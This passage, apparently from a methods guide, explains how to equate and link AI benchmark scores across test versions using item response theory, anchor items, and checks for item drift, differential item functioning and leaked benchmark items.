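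For the last condition, Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, proposed measuring how much the conversions for separate subgroups differ. Suppose half the panel comes from one developer, and a conversion based only on that half would turn a 66 into a 72, while one based on the other half would turn it into a 68. The overall conversion to 70 is then off by 2 points for each half, or 0.2 standard deviations on the old version. METR's data contain a hint of this problem. METR had also replaced the software that runs its tasks, and it tried five models on the old tasks with both systems. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software, but the three Anthropic models did not. A conversion based on OpenAI models might therefore have been wrong for Anthropic's, although the differences were small.

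Some pairs of versions are close in difficulty. *NOLLI* (2026) is a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, and for all 12 models that scored above the floor, the results in the two languages agreed to within a 10-point margin. Four of the models still showed detectable differences of up to 4.8 points. Differences of that size allow a rough comparison of models across languages, but a tester who switched languages without correcting the scores could not confirm a 5-point gain.

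If a pair of versions fails one of these conditions, the tester can still convert scores between them, but the conversion is a link rather than an equating. It holds only for models like those in the panel, tested in the same way.

### The error in the link

Equating leaves some error even when the versions appear to meet the conditions. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) draws random sets of questions and reports each model's score relative to one reference model's. GPT-4o's relative score was 88.1, 90.2 and 91.5 on three sets of 1,000 questions, so comparing scores with a single reference model's did not remove all the differences between the sets.

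For a panel that has taken both versions, the standard error of a linear link is roughly

SE = S × √((1 − r)(2 + (1 + r)z²)/N)

where S is the panel's standard deviation on the old version, r is the correlation between its scores on the two versions, N is the number of test-takers in the panel, and z is the distance of the score from the panel's average, in standard deviations. The formula assumes roughly normal distributions and independent test-takers. In the worked example S is 10 and z is 1. If r is 0.9 and the panel has ten models, the standard error is 2.0 points. With 3,000 students in place of ten models, it would be 0.1.

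Suppose an older model, not in the panel, scored 65 on the old version. The new model's 66 converts to 70, a gain of 5 points. Each model's score has a standard error of 1.5 points from run to run, which the conversion shrinks to 1.25 for the new model. Without the error in the link, the standard error of the gain is √(1.5² + 1.25²) = 1.95, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points. Adding the link's error raises the standard error to √(1.95² + 2.0²) = 2.8 and widens the interval to −0.4 to 10.4, so the tester can no longer rule out that there was no improvement.

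Running the two models more often would shrink the 1.95 but not the 2.0. Testing more new models wouldn't shrink the 2.0 either, because their scores all go through the same conversion. *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* (Dorans, Moses and Eignor, 2010) points out that one error in a conversion can affect everybody's score. If five new models all seem to have gained 5 points, one bad link could explain all five gains. A bad link matters much less when comparing two of those new models with each other, since both took the new version. From 1994 to 2016, the makers of the SAT, another American admissions test, linked each new version to four old ones, partly so that a bad link would stand out.

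A panel of ten models usually gives less information than ten independent test-takers. Students share teachers and textbooks, but a sample of thousands draws on many schools. Models from one developer may share training data, methods and even some of their weights, so if the new version is unusually easy for one of them, it probably will be for the others too. Suppose that such departures from the general pattern correlate at 0.3 across the panel. Ten models then give only as much information about the average difference between the versions as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7, independent ones, and the standard error in the example rises from 2.0 to about 3 points. Even with a thousand models correlated to that degree, it would still be about 2.4.

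Two models from the same family can change the link considerably. Of METR's seven models, the only two with short horizons are both versions of GPT-4. Without them, the slope of the linear link falls from 1.27 to 1.06, and an old horizon of 10 minutes converts to about 11 minutes instead of 6. Costa fitted a similar link by regression to METR's figures as of August 2026 and found that the slope stayed between 1.13 and 1.28 when any one model was left out. But leaving out one version of GPT-4 still keeps the other, so a tester should leave out whole families.

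Costa also calculated that links based on six or seven models had an 80% chance of detecting a slope only if it differed from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 to 31 models, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. In the worked example, a 10% error in the slope moves the equivalent of a 66 by 1 point and the equivalent of a 90 by 3. A tester who can run only ten models should choose them from several developers, with scores that cover the whole range of interest. If the slope still depends on one family of models, as it does in METR's table, it is safest to convert only scores within the range that the other models cover.

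## Fit an item response model and link the rounds

A total score doesn't show which items a model passed. A tester who has kept that record can estimate how hard each item is and how able each model is, even if the models didn't all take the same items. The formulas for doing this belong to item response theory (IRT), and the simplest is the Rasch formula.

### Discrimination and guessing

The Rasch formula assumes that the odds of success rise equally fast with ability on every item. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each item its own discrimination, a:

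p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

For an item of difficulty 0 with discrimination a = 1, the chance of success rises from 27% at ability −1 to 73% at ability 1. If a is 2, it rises from 12% to 88%, and if a is 0.5, only from 38% to 62%. An item with very low discrimination may be faulty. Hofmann and colleagues found that many such items had the wrong answer marked as correct.

The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for success by guessing:

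p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

On a question with four options, c should be near 0.25. Difficulty is now the ability at which the success rate is halfway between the floor and 100%, or 62.5% here. Leaving out the floor can badly distort the estimated gain. Suppose a model scores 30% on equally hard four-option items and its successor scores 60%. Under the Rasch formula, the gain is 1.25 logits. With a floor of 25% and a discrimination of 1, it is 2.5 logits, because nearly all of the first model's 30% came from guessing.

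Truong and Koyejo prove that under the Rasch formula, the number of items a model passes contains all the information about its ability, regardless of which ones it passes. If every model takes every item, Rasch abilities therefore rank the models exactly as percentages do, so the formula is useful mainly when models have taken different items. The two-parameter formula weights each pass by the item's discrimination, and the three-parameter formula also depends on which items a model passed. Li and colleagues describe two models that both got 83.3% on WinoGrande but received abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the harder and more discriminating items. When they split the benchmark at random, rankings by ability agreed better between the halves than rankings by accuracy did (a correlation of 0.98 against 0.94), which suggests that such differences are not just noise.

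The two-parameter model makes comparisons depend on the items again. In the worked example, model B led model A by 0.61 logits on every item. Under the two-parameter model, the same difference in ability becomes 1.22 logits on an item with a discrimination of 2 and about 0.3 on an item with a discrimination of 0.5. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) kept to the Rasch formula for this reason in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. The extra parameters also need more data, and they don't always help. Li and colleagues compared the two- and three-parameter models on five benchmarks and found that the guessing parameter clearly helped only on TruthfulQA.

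All three item response models assume a single ability, so an AI model with a higher ability has a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by placing AI models and items on a map, where the distance between them affects the chance of success. Most testers take the simpler approach of fitting each benchmark separately. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they put six benchmarks on a single scale, and also when they used item response models with several abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 171 AI models and eight safety benchmarks, shows that separate fits lose no information about the items as long as no item depends on more than one ability.

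### Why the scale has no natural zero or unit

The tester starts with a grid of results that has a row for each model and a column for each item. The software then estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty by finding the values that make the observed grid most probable. For the Rasch formula, it can start from rough difficulties and find, for each model, the ability at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. It then keeps those abilities fixed and does the same for each item's difficulty, repeating both steps until the estimates stop changing. The grid can have empty cells, but an item that every model passed or every model failed has no finite difficulty and has to be left out.

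The data cannot settle where zero is. Model A at 0.41 and test X at 0 give a 60% chance of success, and so do 10.41 and 10. If the software also estimates discrimination, the unit is arbitrary too. Hanson and Beguin (1999), in *Separate Versus Concurrent Estimation of IRT Item Parameters*, set out the algebra. Choose any positive number u and any number s, and replace

- each ability with u × ability + s
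- each difficulty with u × difficulty + s
- each discrimination with discrimination / u.

The product a(ability − difficulty) stays the same, so every predicted probability does too. The guessing floor needs no adjustment.

Programs set the ability scale by convention, usually by giving the test-takers an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a tester fits two rounds separately, last year's models and this year's will both average 0, so the ability estimates won't show the year's average progress. It shows up only in the anchor items, which seem to have become easier.

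### An example with four anchors

Suppose two rounds share four anchor items, and the tester has fixed every discrimination at 1, so that only the zero point needs linking.

| Anchor | Difficulty in round one | Difficulty in round two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If the items themselves haven't changed, the round-two models must be 0.6 logits better on average, and the program has set their higher average to zero. Adding 0.6 to every round-two ability and difficulty puts them on the first scale. A new model at 1.2 on the second scale is therefore at 1.8 on the first. Its chance of passing the hardest anchor is 57% on either scale, because its ability exceeds the anchor's difficulty by 0.3 logits on both (1.2 − 0.9 and 1.8 − 1.5).

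With real data, the four differences would not agree exactly. If they were 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the average would still be 0.6, but with a standard error of about 0.09. That error would shift every round-two model's estimate by the same amount. An anchor that had leaked would also shift the average, so anchors need their own checks.

### Linking the unit as well

If the software estimates discriminations, the tester has to find both u and s. Suppose the round-two estimates for the same anchors are −1.28, −0.48, −0.08 and 0.72. Their average is −0.28 instead of 0.25, and they are closer together.

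The mean/sigma method sets the unit u to the standard deviation of the difficulties in round one divided by that in round two, which here is 1.25. The shift s is 0.25 − 1.25 × (−0.28), or 0.6. The new model's 1.2 now converts to 1.25 × 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.1, instead of 1.8.

The mean/mean method calculates the unit, u, by dividing the average discrimination in round two by the average in round one. If those averages are 1.25 and 1.0, u is 1.25 and the model's converted ability is again 2.1. But if estimation error lowers the round-two average to 1.15, u is 1.15, s is 0.57 and the converted ability is 1.95.

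Both methods need only averages or standard deviations, so a tester can apply them by hand. Mean/sigma ignores the discriminations, as Weeks (2010) notes in the guide to *plink*, an R package for linking. With mean/sigma, one badly estimated difficulty at the end of the range can also stretch the whole scale. Mean/mean avoids this stretching, but it relies on discriminations, which are harder to estimate than difficulties.

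Both methods can also treat a harmless difference as a real one. Suppose a hard anchor has discrimination 0.8 and difficulty 3.0 in one fit, and 1.0 and 2.5 in another, after conversion to the same scale. The difficulties differ by half a logit, but both sets of parameters give almost the same success rates for models with abilities between −1 and 1. At abilities of −1, 0 and 1, the rates are 4%, 8% and 17% in the first fit and 3%, 8% and 18% in the second.

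Curve-matching methods avoid this by comparing predictions instead of parameters. For trial values of u and s, the computer converts the round-two anchors to the first scale and measures how far their curves lie from the round-one curves at many levels of ability. It then adjusts u and s to make the total gap as small as possible. The two usual methods define that gap differently:

- Haebara: the sum, over ability levels and anchors, of (P₁ − P₂)²
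- Stocking–Lord: the sum, over ability levels, of (ΣP₁ − ΣP₂)²

P₁ is the success rate that the round-one parameters predict for an anchor, and P₂ is the rate that the converted round-two parameters predict. Haebara's method penalises a mismatch on any single anchor. Stocking and Lord's method compares expected total scores on the anchors, so an item that looks too hard can offset one that looks too easy. This suits a tester who cares about totals, but it can hide a pair of bad anchors. With either method, the tester should choose ability levels that match those of the tested models, because close agreement elsewhere is of little use.

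### One fit or several

The methods so far all fit the rounds separately and link them afterwards. The tutorial *IRT Equating using mirt* lists two alternatives. The tester can fit all the rounds at once, treating items a model wasn't given as missing data, or fit the first round and then hold the anchor items' parameters at those estimates when fitting the second.

Fitting all the rounds at once uses all the data and needs no separate link. The software must let the groups have different average abilities, or it will treat old and new models as samples from one population. Hanson and Beguin compared this approach with separate fits in a simulation based on two 60-item ACT mathematics tests. They varied the number of shared items (10 or 20), the number of people per test (1,000 or 3,000), the gap between the groups (none or one standard deviation) and the software. The single fit had less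 error more often than not. They still thought the evidence too weak to justify giving up separate fits, and an earlier study had found separate fits more accurate when there were few shared items. *Effect of Noncompensatory Multidimensionality on Separate and Concurrent Estimation* (2001) reports that the comparison can also change when a test measures more than one ability. Separate fits also give two estimates of each anchor's difficulty, so a tester can see for which anchors the estimates disagree.

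If all rounds are fitted together, each new round changes the estimates for old models, which is a problem for anyone publishing a trend. Holding the old item parameters fixed prevents that. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues tested this on 395 models with six benchmarks and on 428 models with the 57 subjects of MMLU. They added the benchmarks or subjects one at a time, in random order, and tried keeping between 10 and 200 anchor questions from each. With 100 anchors from each, the method predicted full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points. Refitting everything at each step took more computation and was no more accurate. Anchors spread across the range of difficulty and discrimination worked much better than the most discriminating items alone.

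The order of the benchmarks was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate fixed parameters remain over several generations of new models. Any mistake in the first round also stays in the scale permanently. A sensible approach is to publish the trend with old parameters fixed and refit everything occasionally as a check. If the two sets of results differ by more than their estimated errors, the tester should find out why before adding another round.

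### Adaptive tests

Once a bank of items is on one scale, models can take different tests drawn from it. An adaptive test starts with an item of medium difficulty, updates the estimate of the model's ability after each answer, and then selects the item that is most informative at that estimate. In the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²p(1−p), where a is the item's discrimination and p is the probability that the AI model passes it, so the test tends to select discriminating items that the AI model has about an even chance of passing.

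Li and colleagues built such a test, called ATLAS, from the linked subsets of items described earlier. They linked 50 subsets of HellaSwag's 5,600 items by mean/sigma, using 3,467 models that had answered every item. The test picks each item at random from the five most informative, to vary which items it uses. In its most precise setting, it stops when the standard error of ability reaches 0.1, after at least 30 items. It needed an average of 41 items, and its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. A standard error of 0.1 implies an average difference of only about 0.08, so the test was less precise than its stopping rule suggested.

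Fluid Benchmarking, by Hofmann and colleagues, uses an adaptive test to follow a model through its training. They fitted two-parameter models to 102 language models' results on six benchmarks, then tested six other models, using copies of each saved at 61 to 94 points in training. Each saved copy is in effect a new round. With ten items per benchmark, the method predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10 places, compared with 20 for ten fixed items chosen by an earlier method. The training curves were also much smoother, with 10.7 compared with 28.3 on an index of step-to-step variation. Further analysis showed that the ability scale improved the predictions, while the adaptive choice of items reduced the noise. The reduction in noise is probably more useful for detecting a real change between two versions of a model.

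### Adding new items to an old scale

An adaptive test can only choose from the items in its bank, and new models eventually pass nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues' Dynamic Boundary Evaluation adds harder or easier items as needed. Its four scales measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones, follows constrained instructions, and resists sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong). Nine open models each attempted every item 40 times. An item became an anchor if at least one of them passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 anchors per scale.

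A new model first takes an adaptive test made of these anchors. If it falls outside the panel's range, a search program combines plain requests with complications, such as a length limit or a persuasive rebuttal, until it finds about 50 items that the new model passes roughly half the time. The nine panel models then attempt those items. The software holds the panel's positions fixed and uses their results to estimate the new items' difficulties on the old scale, without fitting the old anchors again. It then re-estimates the new model's position from the old and new items together.

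Wang and colleagues tried this on five models from families that the panel did not include. The adaptive test differed from the result from all the anchors by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 logits inside the panel's range, and by 0.4 to 0.7 logits outside it on three of the four scales. On refusing harmful requests, the panel's scores ranged from −0.76 to 1.05. Falcon-H1R-7B scored 4.91 on the adaptive test and 3.60 on all the anchors, and adding the 47 new items lowered the second score to 3.28. The final estimate had a standard error of 0.03, but this treats the item difficulties as known exactly, so the change of 0.32 from adding the new items is a better guide to how uncertain the model's position is.

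### Separating a model from its tools

Agents make linking harder because a leaderboard entry is usually a language model combined with a scaffold, and the same pair seldom appears on two leaderboards. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability in two:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model + scaffold − difficulty)))

If a model contributes 0.8 and a scaffold 0.3, the agent has a 65% chance on a task of difficulty 0.5. A scaffold at −0.2 would lower that to 52%. Ge and colleagues used this formula to join four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a test of making software faster. Few agents appear on more than one of these benchmarks, but many models and scaffolds do, so they can serve as anchors. The fitted formula could also predict results for new pairings of a known model with a known scaffold.

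Modelling ability as the sum of a model term and a scaffold term can separate the effect of a better model from that of better tools, but only if the pairings vary enough. Adding a constant to every model's term and subtracting it from every scaffold's leaves the sum unchanged, so only differences between models or between scaffolds are meaningful. If a developer's new model appears only in that developer's new scaffold, a tester cannot tell how much each contributed to the gain. The sum also assumes that a scaffold adds the same number of logits to every model, but a scaffold with step-by-step planning might help a weak model a lot and a strong one hardly at all. A tester can check this assumption by running an old and a new model in both the old and the new scaffold and comparing how much the new scaffold adds to each.

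### Small panels of related models

IRT was developed for tests taken by thousands of pupils, whereas an AI tester may have ten models. Under the Rasch formula, an item's difficulty has a standard error of roughly 1/√(Σp(1−p)), summing over all attempts. With nine models and one attempt each, that is at best 0.67 logits. With 40 attempts per model, it falls to about 0.11, close to what a few hundred pupils would give.

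But repeated attempts only remove the noise between runs, and don't show how hard an item would be for other models. When Wang and colleagues left out one panel model at a time, a typical item's estimated difficulty moved by 0.08 to 0.12 logits, 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as in simulated data that followed the Rasch formula exactly. The extra movement suggests that the models disagree about which items are hard, and more attempts by the same nine models would not resolve this. These disagreements largely averaged out over the full set of anchors, and no model's position moved by more than 0.08 logits. They would average out much less in a link through only five anchors.

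Small panels also limit how complicated the formula can be. Habba and colleagues used a version of the two-parameter model with several abilities. On one suite, their results were unstable with 25 reference models and reliable with about 100, though 25 were enough on MMLU. Sun and colleagues fitted models with two or three abilities to 14 small benchmarks, and most of the fits failed to settle on stable values. A tester with ten or twenty models should usually use the Rasch formula and set the guessing floor from the number of answer options instead of estimating it.

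The models in a panel are also often related. Wang and colleagues' nine include three from the Qwen family, three from Gemma and two from Mistral, so leaving out one model at a time is a weak check, because its relatives usually remain. Li and colleagues ran a stricter test on ARC, a science benchmark, by withholding all 321 models of the Mixtral family when they estimated the item parameters. The average error in estimated ability was 0.091 for those models, against 0.084 for a random set. This small difference is reassuring, but they had 3,296 other models to work with. Hofmann and colleagues took a simpler precaution and removed relatives of the test models from the data.

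### Items that depend on one another

All these models assume that items are independent given ability, meaning that once we know an AI model's ability, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Ten bugs from the same code repository may break this assumption, because an agent that cannot install the software will fail all ten.

Dependence between items makes results look more precise than they are. At a 50% success rate, 100 independent items give a standard error of 0.2 logits. If the items instead form 20 groups of five, and the items in each group always pass or fail together, the true standard error is 0.45. The agreement within each group can also make its items look highly discriminating, and a two-parameter model would then give them extra weight.

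The standard check for dependent items, Yen's Q3, subtracts each item's predicted results from its actual results, then correlates these residuals between pairs of items. Li and colleagues found an adjusted correlation above 0.2 in only 0.2% to 2.1% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. Their benchmarks consist of short, separate questions, so agent tasks may well show more dependence. If a tester finds groups of dependent items, the simplest remedy is to resample whole groups when calculating the error.

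The same problem arises when a scale combines whole benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Lin and Lin duplicated benchmarks in their collection, which added no information. With equal weights, this moved the models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced that to 0.63.

### Models beyond the calibrated range

Models change more from year to year than pupils do, and next year's models will probably be better than any in the panel. Li and colleagues estimated the ARC item parameters from 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error in ability rose modestly, from 0.084 to 0.126, but the later models came from the same public leaderboard. A new frontier model may differ much more from the old panel.

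New items only partly solve this. An item at 3.3 on Wang and colleagues' harmful-request scale suits Falcon, but the best panel model, at 1.05, should pass it only about 10% of the time, or 4 times in 40, and the weakest less than 2% of the time. The item's difficulty is estimated from a handful of passes and depends on the assumption that the Rasch curve has the right shape that far from its middle. If the real curve is steeper or shallower, the new model's position will be wrong, and running the model again won't reveal the error.

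It is safer to add a stronger model to the panel that passes a fair share of both the old anchors and the new items, as in a chain of intermediate models. If no such model exists, the tester can still report that the new model is above the old range and estimate how far above, noting that the estimate depends on the formula.

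## Check that the anchors have not changed

A link through repeated items fails if the items drift, meaning that their difficulty changes over time for test-takers of the same ability. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. A difference in pass rates does not establish drift or DIF, because a more able group passes more often even on items with neither problem. *Differential Item Functioning*, a review by Wallin and Huang (2026), treats separating DIF from a real difference in ability as the central problem.

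If an anchor leaks into the training data of this year's models, it is still just as hard for last year's model, so the leak causes differential item functioning (DIF) between the two groups of models. A stricter grader affects both years' models, so it causes drift. DIF and drift are hard to tell apart when testing pupils, but someone testing AI models can often distinguish them by running an old model again.

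### Checking the four anchors

In the earlier example, the difficulties of all four anchors fell by 0.6 between rounds, so a new model at 1.2 on the second scale converted to 1.8 on the first. Suppose the hardest anchor has leaked, and its estimated difficulty in round two is −1.1 instead of 0.9. The average difference rises from 0.6 to 1.1, and the new model now converts to 2.3. If the best model in round one was at 1.4, the new model's lead over it grows from 0.4 to 0.9 because of one item. The median difference is still 0.6, so comparing it with the average reveals the problem.

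| Anchor | Round one | Round two | Difference | Displacement, average link | Displacement, median link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 2.6 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

The first check is to plot the round-two difficulties against the round-one difficulties. Sound anchors fall on a straight line, which here is 0.6 logits below the diagonal. Anchor 4 is 2 logits below that line. The plot needs results for each item, which is one reason *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for developers to publish them. The paper also shows MMLU items on which some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse, and such items make poor anchors in any round.

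The next step is to calculate each anchor's displacement, which is its new difficulty, converted to the old scale, minus its old difficulty. A negative value means the item has become easier. In the table, the average link makes the three sound anchors look half a logit harder, because displacements around an average must sum to zero. In *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations*, Stahl and Muckle (2007) produced this effect on purpose by changing wrong answers to right ones in simulated tests. Whenever the altered items all became easier, the untouched ones seemed to become harder. This false shift was large enough to look significant only when half the items had been altered, a situation they compare to a serious security breach.

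*How much item drift is too much?* (O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues, 2013) reports that two American medical boards use a displacement limit of 0.6 logits. One board typically flags 10% to 25% of its anchors, and the other flags 5% to 15% on its largest exams. An older rule of thumb is 0.5 logits. These limits suit exams taken by hundreds of people. With nine models and one attempt each, an item's difficulty has a standard error of at least 0.67 logits, so the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 0.95. A limit of 0.5 would flag roughly 60% of stable anchors. An AI tester should therefore flag an anchor only when its displacement is both large enough to matter and well outside its standard error.

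A formal test can then check whether a suspect anchor favours the new models. The Mantel–Haenszel test compares old and new models with similar scores on the other items. Suppose 40 old and 40 new models have taken the suspect anchor, and the tester sorts them into two bands by those scores. In the lower band, 5 of 20 old models and 10 of 20 new ones pass it. In the upper band, 10 of 20 old models and 15 of 20 new ones do. The test combines the bands into one odds ratio:

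odds ratio = Σ(new passes × old failures / N) / Σ(new failures × old passes / N)

N is the number of models in a band. The ratio is 7.5/2.5 = 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.1, so under the Rasch formula the anchor is about 1.1 logits easier for new models than for equally able old ones. With 80 models, counting repeated runs of the same model only once, a ratio this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

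Testers who have an item response model can use a likelihood-ratio test instead. They fit the model twice, once with the suspect item's difficulty equal in both rounds and once with it free to differ. Both fits keep the other anchors' difficulties equal across rounds, so that the rounds share a scale. If the log-likelihood rises from −512.0 to −508.5, twice the rise is 7.0. That exceeds 3.84, the 5% threshold for one extra parameter, so the difficulty has probably changed. With either test, someone who checks 20 unchanged anchors at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm.

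Testing programmes commonly leave unstable items out of the link, according to *Finding Stability* (2022), a report from the testing organisation ACT. They should remove the worst anchor first, then recalculate, because one bad anchor distorts the displacement of all the others. In the example, removing every anchor displaced by 0.5 or more at once would leave none. Removing an anchor changes the shift by roughly the anchor's displacement divided by the number of anchors left, according to *Displacement measures*, a help page for Winsteps, a program that fits Rasch models. For anchor 4 this is 1.5/3, or 0.5, so removing it brings the shift back from 1.1 to 0.6.

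Another option is to keep every anchor but give outliers less weight, and the median is a simple way to do this. With many sound anchors and normally distributed errors, however, the median is less precise than the average, with a standard error about 25% larger.

After linking again, the tester should report both gains, here 2.3 logits with all four anchors and 1.8 without the fourth, so that readers can see that half a logit depends on whether that one item is kept. Ideally, the tester chooses the rule for removing anchors before seeing how it affects the gain.

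Removing an anchor also requires an explanation of why its difficulty changed. O'Neill and colleagues imagine a question about HIV that tests obscure immunology in 1986 and current events by 1992. Similarly, a question about a little-known software library may become easy for models once thousands of people write about the library. The item then no longer measures what it did, even though nobody leaked it. But the new models may instead have improved most at the skill the item tests, in which case removing it would hide real progress.

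Small amounts of drift matter less. Bilicioglu Gunes and Zeybekoglu Yesil (2026), in *Examining the joint impact of missing data mechanisms and item parameter drift*, simulated a test with eight anchors and made one or two of them harder by 0.25 or 0.5 units. The Stocking–Lord link became noisier but showed no meaningful bias. Even under a simple average, moving two of the eight anchors by 0.5 each shifts the link by only 0.125. The leaked anchor in the example moves by 2 logits and is one of only four, so it distorts the link far more.

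### The circularity in choosing anchors

These checks compare each anchor with a scale that the anchors themselves set. They worked in the example because three of the four anchors agreed. If three had leaked and each had become 2 logits easier, the differences would be 2.6, 2.6, 2.6 and 0.6. The median would be 2.6, so the only sound anchor would seem to have become 2 logits harder, and a tester who followed the steps above would discard it. The new model would come out at 3.8 instead of 1.8.

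More data from the same items would not correct this mistake, because the scale has no natural zero in either round. Wallin and Huang show that the data determine only relative changes in difficulty. The data can show that three anchors have become 2 logits easier relative to the fourth, but not whether the three became easier or the fourth became harder.

Every method has to assume something about how the anchors drift. *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) explains that some methods assume changes in opposite directions cancel out, while others assume most items have not drifted. An average link relies on the first assumption and a median link on the second. The first is implausible for leaks, because leaks only make items easier. The second is reasonable if the tester kept most anchors secret, but not if someone published the whole test.

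Strobl and colleagues propose shifting all of one round's difficulties by the same amount to find the shift at which a few items account for most of the disagreement between rounds. They measure how concentrated the disagreement is with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The method still has to pick one shift, but a plot of the index can show several peaks when the items fall into clusters. If half the anchors had leaked, the tester might see two peaks, one for each half, and would know to look for outside evidence about which half to trust.

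Repeated removal can leave a set of anchors that are consistent with one another but still wrong. *From Displacement to Stability* (Coniam, Lee and Lampropoulou, 2025) used a limit of 0.5 logits on an adaptive English test. The scale settled after four iterations, with 27 of 76 reading anchors and 10 of 36 listening anchors left. The original values came from expert judgement, which may explain why so many failed. But discarding about two thirds of the anchors casts doubt on the assumption that most were sound. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) notes that statistical tests run after such a selection may raise false alarms more often than their stated rate, because they treat the chosen anchors as known in advance.

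Researchers can test the procedure for selecting anchors on simulated data, where they know which prompts have differential item functioning (DIF). *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) simulates the answers of 61 model configurations to 315 prompts in ten languages and adds DIF to some of the prompts. The procedure then picks 40 anchors, and the share of them with added DIF is compared with the share in a random selection. Such a simulation can reveal a bad procedure, but it cannot show that the real anchors drifted in the way the simulation assumed.

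The remaining evidence has to come from outside the scores. It includes records of which items were public and when, results on newly written items, and reruns of old models.

### Translated items

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran these checks on a large scale. They gave 102 language models a set of school mathematics problems (MGSM) in 11 languages, and 103 models a general knowledge test (Global MMLU) in seven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, making them much smaller than the leading ones. They fitted item response models to each language separately to test whether the items kept their properties in translation.

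Difficulty carried over moderately well across languages. On an index where 1 means every language ranks the items identically, the mathematics items scored 0.54 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. This is another reason to prefer the Rasch formula for links across languages. On the knowledge test, items in science and medicine kept their order better than items in business, the humanities and social science.

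To test individual items, Dhar and colleagues chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They then compared every other item with its English version and corrected for the number of tests. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the knowledge items showed significant DIF. Swahili had the highest rate on the knowledge test, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on mathematics, at 63%. The average shift was 1.14 logits in mathematics and 1.50 in general knowledge. With about 100 models, chance alone would shift an item of medium difficulty by about 0.2 logits, so most of the average shift is probably real.

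The choice of anchors is circular, however, because it uses the same results as the test. If translation into Swahili made all the anchors harder by the same amount, their ranks would stay the same and the method would count the added difficulty as lower ability in Swahili. The percentages therefore describe how items moved relative to the steadiest quarter of items.

These results are compatible with the close agreement between the English and Korean versions of the NOLLI puzzles, since shifts in opposite directions cancel in a total score. But a tester who links an English round to a Swahili one through a handful of translated items cannot rely on the shifts cancelling. It is better to run one model in both languages, or to check each item before using it as an anchor.

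### What changes an anchor in AI tests

When an anchor fails a check, the tester can narrow down the cause by regrading the old model's stored answers with the current grader and by running the old model again under current conditions.

| What changed | Old answers, regraded | Old model, run again |
|---|---|---|
| New models have seen the item | Same score | Same score |
| The environment or tools | Same score, unless the grader checks live data | Different score |
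| The task's instructions | Same score | Different score |
| The task's tests, or the grader | Different score | Different score |

#### Leaked items

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because an audit found both leaked and broken items. In each task, a model must fix a real fault in an open-source program, and hidden tests check the fix. The audit covered 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way, such as with a function name that the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

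GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible and that a model without inside knowledge should nearly always fail. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the instructions did not mention. The model correctly recalled in its written reasoning that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. On a test of 500 tasks, 31 are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI does not say how many of the 31 the model solved through leaked knowledge, so the comparison shows only that leaks could affect scores by that much.

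OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about what they remembered of every task, over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. This shows that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but their recall does not measure how much this exposure raised their scores.

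Item statistics can also help identify leaked anchors. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports that contaminated items tend to be easier and less discriminating, while items with writing errors are harder and more discriminating. But an easy item has not necessarily leaked. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that easy items are plausibly more likely to recur online. It recommends estimating difficulty from reference models that are older than the benchmark or have verifiably clean training data, then comparing suspect items with others of equal difficulty.

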